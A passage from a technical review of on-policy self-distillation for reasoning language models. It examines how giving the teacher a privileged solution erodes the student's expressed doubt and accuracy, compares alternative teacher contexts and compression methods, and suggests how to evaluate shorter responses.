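The percentage drops appear to be relative, so the first row would be a fall from 54.7 to about 32. Two other models got worse. Qwen3-1.7B lost about 46% with thinking on, and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct ended below its starting score.

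Removing the reasoning from the teacher's context and leaving only the write-up helped, but it did not make the training safe. Qwen3-8B trained this way in thinking mode reached training scores comparable to GRPO's, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling. A developer who watched only the training score would have missed the decline. With thinking off, the model expressed little doubt to begin with, so training had less of it to suppress. Its accuracy on the easier AMC 2023 problems rose from 67% to 73%, with responses about half as long.

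SDPO's learning rate was ten times higher than the other method's, which could have made the comparison unfair. When Kim and colleagues lowered SDPO's rate to match, the decline was slower, but the student still ended up reasoning in the same way.

### Asking the teacher to sound unsure

Telling the teacher to express doubt while still showing it the full solution helps only a little. Kim and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for a detailed solution from scratch and told the model to "include as much uncertainty or ambiguity in the explanation". Average length rose from 1,873 to 3,098 tokens and markers rose from 8.8 to 31.4, recovering 11% of the lost length and 13% of the lost markers. Students trained with this prompt did slightly better on AIME 2024 than those trained with the ordinary one, but still did much worse than the untrained model.

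More markers would not necessarily have improved the teaching. A "wait" is useful at a step that may be wrong, but a model that writes it because the prompt asked for hesitation may put it at other steps.

Changing the teacher's mode is a stronger intervention. When Kim and colleagues ran OPSD on Qwen3-1.7B with OPSD's usual mix of modes (thinking on for the teacher, off for the student), the student's responses got longer and its accuracy rose at first, but accuracy then steadily declined. With thinking on for both copies, accuracy fell from the start. Some of OPSD's gain may therefore come from teaching a non-thinking model to think, which doesn't require showing the teacher a solution.

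### Confidence that the student cannot justify

A well-informed teacher can teach badly even if every prediction it makes is sensible. Suppose a problem has two plausible methods, only one of which works. The student can't tell which from the problem statement, but could find out by trying a small case first. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it gives the working method a probability of 0.98 and trying the small case 0.02.

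Over many such problems, each method is the right one half the time. The student's best match under forward KL is the average of the teacher's predictions, which gives each method a probability of 0.49 and trying the small case 0.02. If the student can't recover from a wrong choice, it succeeds about 51% of the time, although trying the small case first would nearly always have worked. Collecting more problems doesn't help, because the teacher's individual predictions include almost no testing and so their average doesn't either.

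Robert and Qader trace this result to robotics, where Weihs and colleagues named it the imitation gap. They contrast it with a successful case in which researchers trained a driving agent that had access to the exact layout of the scene, then trained a second agent, which had only a camera, to imitate it. The second agent could recover the layout from the image. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged context is safe if the student can reconstruct it at test time and harmful if the student has to assume it.

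This rule is helpful but hard to apply to mathematics. A well-posed problem determines its answer, so in principle the student can always reconstruct the solution. Whether it can do so in practice depends on its ability and on how many tokens it may write, so showing the teacher a given solution could be safe for one student and harmful for another.

In the example, the forward KL can't fall below 0.98 × log 2, or about 0.68, unless the student can tell the problems apart. This may explain why *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) found that the gap between teacher and student did not shrink in OPSD, though it shrank steadily in ordinary on-policy distillation. The OPSD students also began to refer to a "reference solution" that was not in their prompts, and did so increasingly often over 100 training steps. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then declined.

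### Showing less of the solution

Showing the teacher only the final answer is easy, but its effect depends on where the teacher's probabilities come from. In strong-to-weak distillation, they come from a stronger model. Robert and Qader cite an experiment of this kind from *DOPD* (2026), by Yu and colleagues, which tested the student on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. The student scored 63.0 when the teacher had no privileged context and 59.5 when the teacher saw the answer. Showing the teacher step-by-step hints without the calculations raised the score to 71.3.

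Those figures don't carry over directly to self-distillation. A strong teacher can be useful without extra context, but a self-teacher with the student's current weights, the same prompt and no extra context makes the same predictions as the student, so the student learns nothing from it. Robert and Qader also summarize a self-distillation study by Kaur and colleagues (2026), in which showing the teacher only the final answer left students close to where they started. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that the short write-up removes little doubt. It fits less well with Robert and Qader's ranking, which lists the bare answer as the riskiest context, though they say the evidence only partly supports that ranking.

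According to the same summary, privileged context lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned ones. A full demonstration gave the largest gains when students had few tokens for their answers, and the effect reversed as the limit rose. A context chosen under a tight token limit could therefore be wrong for a model that will run with a generous one.

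Another option is to show part of the reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Absolute Imitation*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of self-distillation target. One teacher had the whole reference solution, and another had the first half with the final answer removed. The third target, called AR-OPD, blends the two teachers' predictions:

log target = log half + λ · (log full − log half) − constant

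The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. At λ = 0 the target is the half-solution teacher, and at λ = 1 it is the full-solution teacher. In the running example, the full teacher gave "Wait" 0.04, "Therefore" 0.60 and everything else 0.36. If a half-solution teacher gave them 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45, the blend at λ = 0.6 would give "Wait" 0.07. That restores a little of the doubt but is still below the student's initial 0.20.

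Averaged over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code, science and medicine, the untrained model scored 58.2, the half-solution student 65.2, the full-solution student 67.9 and the AR-OPD student 70.3. Robert and Qader write that some work finds the first half of the reasoning preferable to the whole. In these results, the half-solution student did worse than the full-solution student on six of the seven benchmarks, and only the AR-OPD blend had a higher average than the full solution.

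The blend's lead is less secure than it looks, at least in mathematics. The headline scores of 74.6 on MATH500 and 57.5 on AMC 2023 match the best results in a sweep over λ, but those came from different settings (0.8 and 0.6, respectively). At 0.6, the listed default, MATH500 came to 71.6, almost the same as the 71.8 at λ = 1. On AMC 2023, a difference of 2.5 points is a single problem. The count of "shortcut" responses, such as appeals to an unseen solution, fell from 23 to 18 at the last checkpoint. The average over all 21 checkpoints fell from 12.95 to 7.52, which is better evidence.

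Zhang also tested how well the teachers' scores separated correct responses from wrong ones. The half-solution teacher scored a correct response above a wrong one 76.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the full-solution teacher. The extra signal from the second half, used alone, did so only 58.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. So most of the information about correctness was already in the first half.

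The share of the solution shown to the teacher can also vary during training. Robert and Qader describe *ATESD* (2026), by Han and colleagues, in which a small controller reveals more when the student's progress stalls and less when the student learns quickly. The method improved mean@12 by 0.95 to 2.33 points on three sizes of Qwen3. The teacher and student disagreed steadily more as more of the reasoning was revealed, and revealing all of it was not reliably the best fixed setting.

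### Correcting the student's own attempt

A reference solution usually differs from the student's attempt in notation, order and phrasing, even when both are correct. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) replaces the reference solution in the self-teacher's prompt with a critique that follows the attempt step by step. A separate model, QwQ-32B, writes the critique after reading the problem, the reference solution and the student's attempt. It copies the correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step with a correct one in the student's style, and continues from there.

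The copying is essential because language models tend to continue a repeated passage the way it continued the first time, which researchers attribute to attention circuits called induction heads. If the critique repeats a correct step, the teacher gives that step's tokens a high probability when it scores the student's response. The probability drops sharply where the critique departs from the student's text. Kara and Ersoy illustrate this with token-by-token plots of individual responses, in which the teacher gave negative scores almost everywhere when shown the reference solution, even on a fully correct response.

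Small changes to the critique undo the effect. When the critic quoted the whole attempt and added a correction afterwards, the teacher also rewarded the mistake. When the critic wrote that a step was correct without repeating it, the correct tokens got negative scores. If the student had run out of tokens while still guessing, the critic had to write most of the solution, so the signal looked much like the one from the reference solution.

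The student was Qwen3-1.7B, and each method answered 30 test problems 12 times. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Method | Average | Majority vote | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 19.72 | 26.67 | 76.67 |
| Reference solution | 30.56 | 43.33 | 86.67 |
| Step-aligned critique | 35.83 | 56.67 | 90.00 |

Showing the teacher a critique instead of the reference solution raises the student's score by 5.27 points on average, but the evidence is weak. With 360 responses per method, the standard error of that difference could be as large as 3.5 points, not counting variation from the choice of problems. Kara and Ersoy also used the test problems to pick the best checkpoint separately for each method and each column. Both self-distilled students had thinking mode off while their teachers had it on, so the critique method's 16-point lead over GRPO may not come from the critique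 alone.

This experiment tests the form of the context better than its amount, because the teacher has roughly as much information as before. The critic works from the reference solution, and a corrected attempt ends with the right answer. A 32-billion-parameter model supplies the text, although the training probabilities still come from the student's own weights. Copying the student's correct steps should also preserve any doubts expressed in them, but Kara and Ersoy compared accuracy and length, not uncertainty markers.

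### Subtracting what the solution predicts alone

*Purified OPSD* (2026) keeps the full solution and tries to remove its unwanted influence by calculation. It adds another copy of the model, which has the solution in its prompt but not the problem. Anything this copy predicts as strongly as the ordinary teacher does presumably reflects the solution's wording and not an understanding of the problem. Write P₀ for the initial model with only the problem, T for the ordinary teacher and R for the solution-only copy. The new target is

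target(v) ∝ P₀(v) · ( T(v) / R(v) )^(1/β)

where β controls the strength of the correction. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), which reproduces the method with its official code, gives one further detail. A smooth cap limits how far the ratio can move any token.

Suppose that in the running example the solution-only copy gives "Wait" 0.05, "Therefore" 0.55 and everything else 0.40. Both informed copies give "Wait" similarly low probabilities, so the ratio between them is close to one. With β = 1 and no cap, the new target for "Wait" is 0.17, compared with 0.04 from the ordinary teacher and 0.20 from the initial model, so it keeps most of the initial model's doubt.

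*Purified OPSD* reports far better results than standard OPSD on models that reason at length, and Robert and Qader note that the students' uncertainty markers stayed stable. The method has a drawback besides the additional forward passes. If the solution alone makes a correct and important step predictable, the ratio for that step is also close to one, and the student gets little push towards it. The subtraction therefore discounts a useful equation that happens to appear in the solution just as it discounts a stylistic habit.

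### Rubrics, and material from the wrong problem

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain without giving a particular way to reach it. In *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to write a rubric from the question alone, usually with about eight criteria, and then gave these rubrics to a frozen self-teacher as context. They trained Qwen3-8B on science questions and evaluated it on six benchmarks, three with short answers and three that a grader scores against rubrics.

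They also gave the teacher a rubric for a different question, a control that most studies of privileged context lack. Another version used one generic template throughout. The table shows average scores.

| Teacher's context | Short answers | Rubric-graded | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 73.3 | 58.5 | 65.9 |
| Reference answer (OPSD) | 74.1 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| Generic rubric | 74.2 | 65.6 | 69.9 |
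| Rubric for another question | 74.7 | 65.2 | 70.0 |
| Rubric for this question | 75.4 | 65.8 | 70.6 |

The right rubric raised scores by 4.7 points and the wrong one by 4.1. On the rubric-graded benchmarks the choice of rubric hardly mattered, perhaps because any rubric leads to the full, organized answers that such grading rewards. Relevance may matter more on the short-answer benchmarks, where the right rubric gained 2.1 points and the wrong one 1.4, but these differences are small.

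Gu and colleagues suggest that the teacher makes up for a bad rubric by using the reference answer. In their own equations, however, the teacher at this stage has only the question and the rubric. Much of the benefit more likely comes from having any set of criteria in the prompt. A model could have written everything in even the correct rubric from the question, so the rubric easily meets Robert and Qader's test for safe context.

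Worked solutions appear to have a similar effect. *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes a version of OPSD in which the teacher is shown the current problem and a worked solution to a different one. Students improved about as much as they do under standard OPSD, so in those experiments the gain did not depend on showing the teacher the right derivation or answer. The paper concludes that seeing a worked solution changes the teacher's general behavior, and that the student may be learning this change.

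Such a gain could also come from a difference in thinking mode between teacher and student. Robert and Qader also point out that even random training signals can raise the scores of Qwen models, an effect that researchers did not find on Llama or OLMo. Showing the teacher a mismatched solution controls for both possibilities if everything else stays the same.

Together with Kim and colleagues' results, these controls suggest that much of OPSD's gain may come from features that any worked solution would provide, while the loss of doubt may grow with how much the right solution reveals. If so, showing the teacher the right solution instead of a mismatched one would do some students more harm than good. One could test this by training students with matched and mismatched solutions side by side and comparing their uncertainty markers as well as their accuracy.

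### When a fuller solution helps

More context is not always worse. In *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a self-teacher different amounts of reasoning from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B. The student was Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, and the scores are averages over three mathematics competitions.

| Method | Teacher's context | Score |
|---|---|---|
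| Untrained model | – | 59.2 |
| GRPO | none | 60.6 |
| Checked self-distillation | answer only | 61.7 |
| Checked self-distillation | three-sentence hint and answer | 61.7 |
| Checked self-distillation | outline of steps and answer | 62.5 |
| Checked self-distillation | full reasoning | 63.9 |
| OPSD | full reasoning | 59.7 |

In the "checked" runs, an automatic checker marks each response right or wrong, and only that verdict determines whether the update makes the response's tokens more or less likely. The teacher only changes how strongly the update affects each token, and in most of these runs it does so only in wrong responses. The teacher therefore can't make a "wait" in a correct response less likely, whatever the teacher's prompt contains. Response lengths stayed close to those of the untrained model.

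OPSD used the same reasoning as a direct target, and its students' scores fell from 63.3 at step 25 to 55.8 at step 150, while their responses shrank from about 16,800 tokens to 12,500. The contrast between the two uses of the full reasoning is more convincing than the ranking of the contexts. Each score comes from 360 responses to 90 problems, which is too few to establish that the difference between 63.9 and 61.7 is real.

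### A way to choose

Kim and colleagues' first experiment makes a good screening test. The model answers the audit problems with each candidate context in its prompt, and the tester records accuracy, length and markers. A promising context raises accuracy a lot while removing little of the doubt the model expresses. In their results, the short write-up raised accuracy by 48 points and removed 23 markers per response. Adding the reasoning raised accuracy by another 20 points and removed another 151 markers.

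Screening can rule out a context but can't show that it is safe, since the write-up passed this test and still lowered accuracy in training. The next step is to compare short training runs that use the leading candidate with runs that use the same kind of material from a different problem and runs that use GRPO without a teacher. All of them should use the thinking mode and token limit planned for the finished model. They need to last at least 100 steps, and 150 would be better, because the OPSD students above peaked by step 25. The developer should compare the final checkpoints on kinds of problems that are not in the training data.

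Which context to try first depends mostly on the student. For an instruction-tuned model that gives fairly short answers, the full solution is a reasonable starting point, and Zhang's blend is worth trying if the student begins citing solutions it can't see. For a model that reasons at length about varied problems, the full solution should not be a direct target. If a program can check the answers, it is safer to use the result of that check to set the direction of each update and the solution only to adjust its size.

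The choice also depends on what material is available. A step-aligned critique suits problems the student can partly solve, but it needs a critic that can solve them reliably. For code, error messages and failed tests are a natural choice because the student can often get the same feedback after deployment. For open-ended questions, a generic rubric costs almost nothing and should be the first baseline. If material from the wrong problem works as well as matched material, the developer can stop paying for matched solutions and use the cheaper prompt.

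## Judging whether shorter responses are a gain or a loss

A self-distilled student usually ends up writing shorter responses, whichever context the teacher is given. Shorter responses take less compute to generate, and they have come with higher accuracy in chemistry and code but often with lower accuracy in competition mathematics. The saving in tokens looks the same in both cases, so a developer has to find out what the missing text contributed.

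### Where shorter answers were also better

Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on science questions and on tool use, where the model must turn a user's request into the correct software call. The table gives the best accuracy, in percent, that each method reached within five hours, using the better of two variants for GRPO.

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | Olmo-3-7B, SDPO |
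|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 57.5 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's. On chemistry with Olmo, they were an eleventh as long, and accuracy was 22.5 points higher. But SDPO did worse than GRPO on biology with both models and on tool use with Olmo, so shorter responses weren't always better. On the contest programming problems described earlier, SDPO's responses were also shorter, and its lead was clearest on the medium and hard questions. All these comparisons are with GRPO, which often lengthens responses, so they may overstate how much SDPO shortened the original model's responses.

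One pair of answers shows the kind of text that a model can do without. The question was which of four values describes how a certain molecule divides between octanol and water. After GRPO, Qwen3-8B wrote 5,549 tokens, including "Wait" 25 times and a remark that it was going in circles. It calculated 10 to the power 1.85 four times, getting about 69.3 each time (the correct figure is 70.8), and then chose 1.85, which is wrong. After SDPO, it wrote 764 tokens. It argued that the molecule's balance of water-repelling and water-attracting parts should put the value between 2 and 3, and chose 2.61, the correct answer and the only option in that range.

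The short answer is an educated guess, not a derivation. But rereading the question can't supply the chemical knowledge the estimate needs. In 25 rounds of "Wait", the model expressed doubt without checking its work, and it missed even the slip in the arithmetic.

### Compressing responses on purpose

Some developers use self-distillation specifically to save tokens. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Compression*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the self-teacher an instruction to be concise instead of a solution. The student doesn't see the instruction and learns to match the teacher by minimizing reverse KL. The loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Every 50 steps, they copy the student's current weights to the teacher.

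The abstract reports 57 to 59% fewer tokens on MATH-500, with accuracy 9 to 16 points higher. The Hugging Face model card for the trained models, published under the method's later name, *CRISP*, reports less favorable results. These are its figures for Qwen3-8B with a 30,000-token limit. "Instruction only" means the model before distillation, with the conciseness instruction in its prompt.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Instruction only | Trained | Tokens saved, instruction only | Tokens saved, trained |
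|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.7 | 95.6 | 95.7 | 38.9% | 56.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 76.2 | 74.2 | 72.9 | 20.2% | 32.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.4 | 62.1 | 58.8 | 13.9% | 28.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 61.5 | 56.8 | 58.5 | 29.5% | 36.2% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 83.0 | 80.9 | 26.8% | 44.7% |

The saving on MATH-500 matches the abstract's, but accuracy there did not change, and the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 3.3 points. The card's grader accepts final answers in either of two formats, so the abstract's larger gains may have come partly from untrained models that lost marks for formatting or ran out of tokens. Results for a Llama-based DeepSeek model also suggest this. Adding the instruction without training raised its MATH-500 score from 71.3% to 80.8%, and one sentence in a prompt is unlikely to make a model that much better at mathematics.

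On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B lost 11.6 points after training. Much of that loss was predictable, because the student's first teacher was the untrained model with the instruction in its prompt, and that model's score had already fallen to 62.1%. A developer can check for such a loss before training by running the proposed teacher prompt on hard problems.

On every benchmark, training saved more tokens than the instruction did. A likely reason is the hard refresh at step 50, when the teacher becomes a copy of the student, whose responses are already shorter. The teacher still has an instruction to be concise, so the target becomes shorter again. The released models come from step 99, by which point the teacher should have changed only once.

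A milder instruction required the teacher to keep case analysis and a final check on hard problems. The resulting student used 31.6% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and scored 4.6 points lower on AIME 2025. It also shortened its responses less everywhere, so it isn't clear whether the requirement preserved the checking or just weakened the compression.

*ConPress* puts several questions into one prompt, which leads the model to spend fewer tokens on each, and then fine-tunes the model on the correct answers, each paired with only its own question. This cut token use by 59% on MATH500 and 33% on AIME 2025. The model wrote these answers without seeing a solution, so they at least contain reasoning it could do unaided. The examples that did so much damage in Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment were also correct, but the model had written them with the solution in view.

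### How varied the problems are

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six types: balancing reactions, counting molecular features, calculating molecular weights, predicting properties, choosing starting materials and predicting products. The tenth of the questions reserved for testing belong to the same six types. The 131 code problems serve for both training and testing. In the mathematics runs, the student trained on about 14,000 distinct problems, each about twice, and was then tested on competitions from outside the training set.

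There are 600 questions on molecular weight alone. After training on several hundred of them, a student model mostly doesn't need to consider alternative methods in its response to the next one. But on an unfamiliar competition problem, choosing the method can take most of the reasoning.

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, shortening responses further began to keep SDPO's training score below GRPO's. GRPO's responses grew longer as the training set grew.

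On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, the student lost more accuracy and more uncertainty markers when SDPO trained on fewer problems, even though the small training sets had looked efficient. GRPO's final accuracy rose as its training set grew.

A smaller set also means more repetition, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. A student that trains repeatedly on one problem can memorize the answer and recite it without reasoning. A better test would keep the number of problems at 512 and change only the number of problem types.

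### Penalizing the markers directly

Uncertainty markers might disappear alongside whatever causes the loss of accuracy without contributing to it. The GRPO run in which Kim and colleagues penalized ten markers, described earlier, tests this without a teacher. It changes the advantage only at the markers:

advantage at a marker = min( ordinary advantage, −0.5 )

In the earlier example of a group with two correct responses out of eight, the penalty lowers the advantage of a "wait" from +1.73 to −0.5 in a correct response but leaves it at −0.58 in a wrong one. If all eight responses are correct, every ordinary advantage is zero, so the update acts only on the markers, unless the code discards such groups.

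The penalty reproduced only part of SDPO's damage. Kim and colleagues suggest that the effect was milder because a list of ten words can't cover every expression of doubt. They had GPT-5 pick out uncertain passages in 9,600 responses from eight models. The list covered 75 to 93% of the most common trigger phrases, depending on the model family. For the DeepSeek family, it left out "I think", which made up 13% of the triggers. SDPO affects such phrases too. When another model counted expressions of uncertainty, including longer ones, it found that SDPO cut them from 21.4 to 9.2 per response, while ordinary GRPO raised them to 24.4.

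A second reason is probably that GRPO still rewards correct answers, so if the student checks its work in words that are not on the list and the check helps, training reinforces those words. SDPO's loss has no separate reward for correct answers. It lowers the probability of words that express doubt, and it also raises the probability of whatever confident continuation the teacher rates as more likely.

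The experiment lacks a control run that penalizes ten equally common words unrelated to doubt. Such a run would be useful because a constant penalty on such frequent tokens could do some harm regardless of their meaning.

### A constraint that drops out

A problem from AIME 2024 shows what a shorter response can lose. It asks for the number of ways to put a digit in each cell of a grid with two rows and three columns. The rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999. The columns, read downwards as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. With a, b, c in the top row and d, e, f in the bottom row, the conditions are

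100(a + d) + 10(b + e) + (c + f) = 999

10(a + b + c) + (d + e + f) = 99

Two digits add up to at most 18, so c + f must be 9, with nothing to carry. The same then holds for b + e and a + d, so the six digits add up to 27. If the top row adds up to S, the bottom row adds up to 27 − S, and the second condition becomes 10S + 27 − S = 99, so S = 8. The top row determines the bottom row, so the answer is the number of ordered triples of digits that add up to 8, which is 45.

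After GRPO training, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gets 45. After SDPO training, the model does most of the same algebra. It works out that a + b + c must be 8 or 9, takes 8 as its first case and finds that each column's two digits add up to 9. It then counts ten possibilities for each column, multiplies them and answers 1000. The model derives the constraint a + b + c = 8 in its printed working but doesn't apply it when counting, although Kim and colleagues describe the error as missing the constraint.

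The shorter response includes a check, but it uses the sample grid from the problem, 008 above 991, which satisfies every condition and would pass however inflated the count was. Almost any other grid from the supposed thousand would have exposed the mistake. For example, the rows of 000 above 999 add up to 999, but the columns add up to only 27. The GRPO response tries two new grids, 800 above 199 and 017 above 982, and both satisfy the conditions. It also contains the line "Wait, let me check if there are constraints I missed."

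A single chosen example can't establish how often this happens, but it makes a count of checking words hard to trust. Both responses contain "check", but only one includes a test that could have failed.

### Longer token limits

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) ran OPSD on five thinking models, using 15,000 mathematics problems and a frozen teacher that saw the full solution. They capped training rollouts at 4,096 tokens but allowed 38,912 in the tests. Each model attempted 90 problems from three competitions, with 16 attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the trained models' scores averaged over three runs.

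| Model | Untrained | Trained | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 | −5.8 (−8.4 to −3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 | −5.5 (−8.1 to −3.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | −5.7 (−8.4 to −3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 | −3.9 (−6.4 to −1.3) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 | −1.4 (−3.1 to +0.2) |

The 17% relative loss mentioned earlier comes from one run of the smallest model, which fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. All fifteen runs ended below their starting points, although Olmo's loss is small enough to be due to chance.

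With test limits of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did about as well as the untrained ones or better. With 32,000 or more, they did about as well or worse. A response that hits the limit before reaching an answer scores zero, so a model that writes less has an advantage when the limit is tight. Invented numbers make the reversal easier to follow:

| Model | Finish within 8,000 tokens | Correct among those | Score at 8,000 | Correct among the rest | Score with no limit |
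|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50% | 90% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Trained | 75% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 70% |

A developer who tested only at 8,000 tokens would report a 15-point gain for a model that had become worse at mathematics. Kim and colleagues saw a similar effect during training. When they limited rollouts to 4,096 tokens, SDPO's training score rose faster than GRPO's at first, but GRPO later caught up. GRPO was consistently better on the competition problems.

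Short training rollouts can't fully explain the losses, although a student trained only on its first 4,096 tokens might stop writing long responses. Kaur and colleagues tested this by distilling Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B under the same cap. When the teacher had no privileged context, the student's score rose from 37.2% to 39.2% and its response lengths barely changed. With the full solution in the teacher's prompt, the student's score fell to 35.0% and its responses got shorter. The rise could be chance, but the 4.2-point gap between the two students is harder to dismiss (95% interval 1.9 to 6.5).

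The type of text in the rollouts also affects the result. When tested with thinking on, Qwen3-4B scored 59.1% before training, 53.2% after OPSD on rollouts with thinking on, and 59.0% after OPSD on rollouts with thinking off. Training on the short, direct answers produced with thinking off seems not to have affected the model's long reasoning.

### Fewer places to change direction

Kaur and colleagues suspect that privileged context removes points where reasoning can change direction. They call a position a fork if the teacher's most likely token has a probability below 0.25, and a lock if that probability is above 0.65. They used Qwen3-4B in thinking mode as the teacher to score one student response to each of 60 problems. When they added the full solution to the teacher's prompt, the median share of forks fell from about 8.3% of positions to 3.5%, and locks rose from 69% to 77%. For an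 instruction-tuned version of the model, forks stayed near 6%.

These shares describe the teacher's predictions on the student's text, and hence the training target, so they are only indirect evidence of what the student does after training. The comparison is also flawed because, to save memory, the researchers scored at most 1,536 tokens of each response in the full-solution condition and up to 3,072 in the others. If forks are less common early in a response, part of the fall comes from the shorter limit.

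The trained students' own text gives clearer evidence. Across the five models, average length fell by 21%, from 19,395 tokens to 15,391. Per response, backtracking words such as "wait" and "actually" fell by 19%, hedges such as "maybe" by 24%, and verification words such as "check" and "verify" by 34%. Per 1,000 tokens, the drops were 2.5%, 4.5% and 17%. Backtracking words and hedges therefore declined roughly in line with length, while verification words declined considerably faster.

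Marker density is a poor guide to accuracy. When Kaur and colleagues applied ordinary distillation only at marker tokens, the student's use of "wait" fell from 3.85 to 3.22 per 1,000 tokens, but average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 38.5%. They say their measurements don't establish that losing forks causes the loss of accuracy.

Another of their experiments suggests that narrow training data is not enough to cause the damage. They trained on 15,000 examples of Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. On unseen competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 lost only 1.6 points and Olmo-3-7B-Think gained 1.8, although Kim and colleagues' account suggests that training this narrow should cause a large loss. The Countdown teacher saw only the final write-up of a worked answer, without the reasoning before it, and this more limited context may have protected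 the students.

### Telling lost padding from lost checking

A fair test compares the trained student with the untrained model, and also with the untrained model when it is instructed to be brief. The last comparison shows how much of the reduction in length was possible without training. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the instruction alone produced about two thirds of the reduction.

The developer first runs every version with the same token limits (4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000) and records how many responses fail to finish. If the student leads only at limits where the untrained model's responses often get cut off, it has become faster rather than more capable. The developer also compares the models using the same total number of tokens. At the average lengths that Kaur and colleagues measured, five responses from the trained student use about as many tokens as four from the untrained model.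 If the shorter style is more efficient, a majority vote over the student's five responses should do at least as well as one over the untrained model's four.

The test problems should be hard and of types absent from the training data. The Qwen3-8B student that lost 11.6 points on AIME 2025 lost none on MATH-500. The developer should group the problems by how often the model solves them before training, because an average dominated by easy problems can hide a large loss on the rest. With 90 problems and 16 responses to each, Kaur and colleagues could estimate a change in average accuracy to within about 3 points. For a single competition of 30 problems, the margin was as wide as 7 points.

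The developer can also check what the extra text achieves by finding the first complete answer in each of the untrained model's long responses and comparing it with the final answer. If the two almost always agree, the text between them is mostly padding. If that text often corrects a wrong answer, it includes checking that the student may need. This comparison requires no new training, but it misses any checking that happens before the first complete answer.

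The last step is for someone who doesn't know which model wrote which response to classify the failures. They should use the problems where the two models' success rates differ most, including both those where the student does better and those where it does worse. Looking only at the problems where it does worse would make any training look harmful.

| Change after training | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
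| Fewer circular or unfinished responses | Lost padding |
| More dropped conditions or missing cases | Lost checking |
| More early commitments to a method that fails | Lost exploration of alternatives |
| More arithmetic slips left uncorrected | Lost checking |
| More correct solutions with a badly formatted answer | A formatting problem, not worse reasoning |

The result may well be mixed, with shortening removing padding on easy problems and checking on hard ones. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes a way to shorten only the responses to easy problems. Its length penalty applies only to problems that the model has already mastered, so giving up quickly on the others doesn't increase the reward. The penalty counts the whole response, including the final write-up, so moving reasoning there doesn't reduce it. Compression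 stops before accuracy collapses, and training then returns to rewarding correct answers alone. A developer could try the same restriction in self-distillation by using the concise teacher only on questions where nearly all of the student's rollouts are correct.

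## Keeping the teacher's wording out of the student with masks and weights

A student can pick up phrases and formats that make sense only to a reader who can see the teacher's prompt, whether or not its responses get shorter. Developers try to keep this wording out by changing how much each token counts in the loss. A mask removes some tokens from the loss, and a weight makes some count for more than others. Most of these schemes need little extra compute because they reuse probabilities the training code already calculates. But each relies on a rough guess about where the unwanted wording will appear.

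### Copied openings and later references

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a student to match a teacher that also sees an expert demonstration or a passage of text. The teacher may begin a response with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", and after training the student sometimes does the same, even though it sees neither. Leaving the first few tokens of each response out of the loss suppressed these openings without harming accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues call this a heuristic fix and consider a more principled one an open problem.

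Masking only the first few tokens can be enough, because the student is trained on the rest of a copied phrase only after it writes the beginning. Suppose the student gives "Based" a probability of 0.001 as its first word and the teacher gives it 0.30. With full-vocabulary forward KL, the gradient on that logit is −0.299, so the update makes "Based" more likely even if the rollout began with another word. Soon some rollouts begin with "Based", and there the teacher gives "on the text" a high probability, so the student learns that too. If the first token is masked, the student rarely writes "Based", so it is rarely trained to continue the phrase.

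The *sdft trainer* documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL training library lists a setting for this, `num_loss_tokens_to_skip`, which drops the first tokens of a completion from the loss. A reasoning model's completion normally starts with its reasoning, so a copied opening in the final answer, perhaps thousands of tokens later, would stay in the loss.

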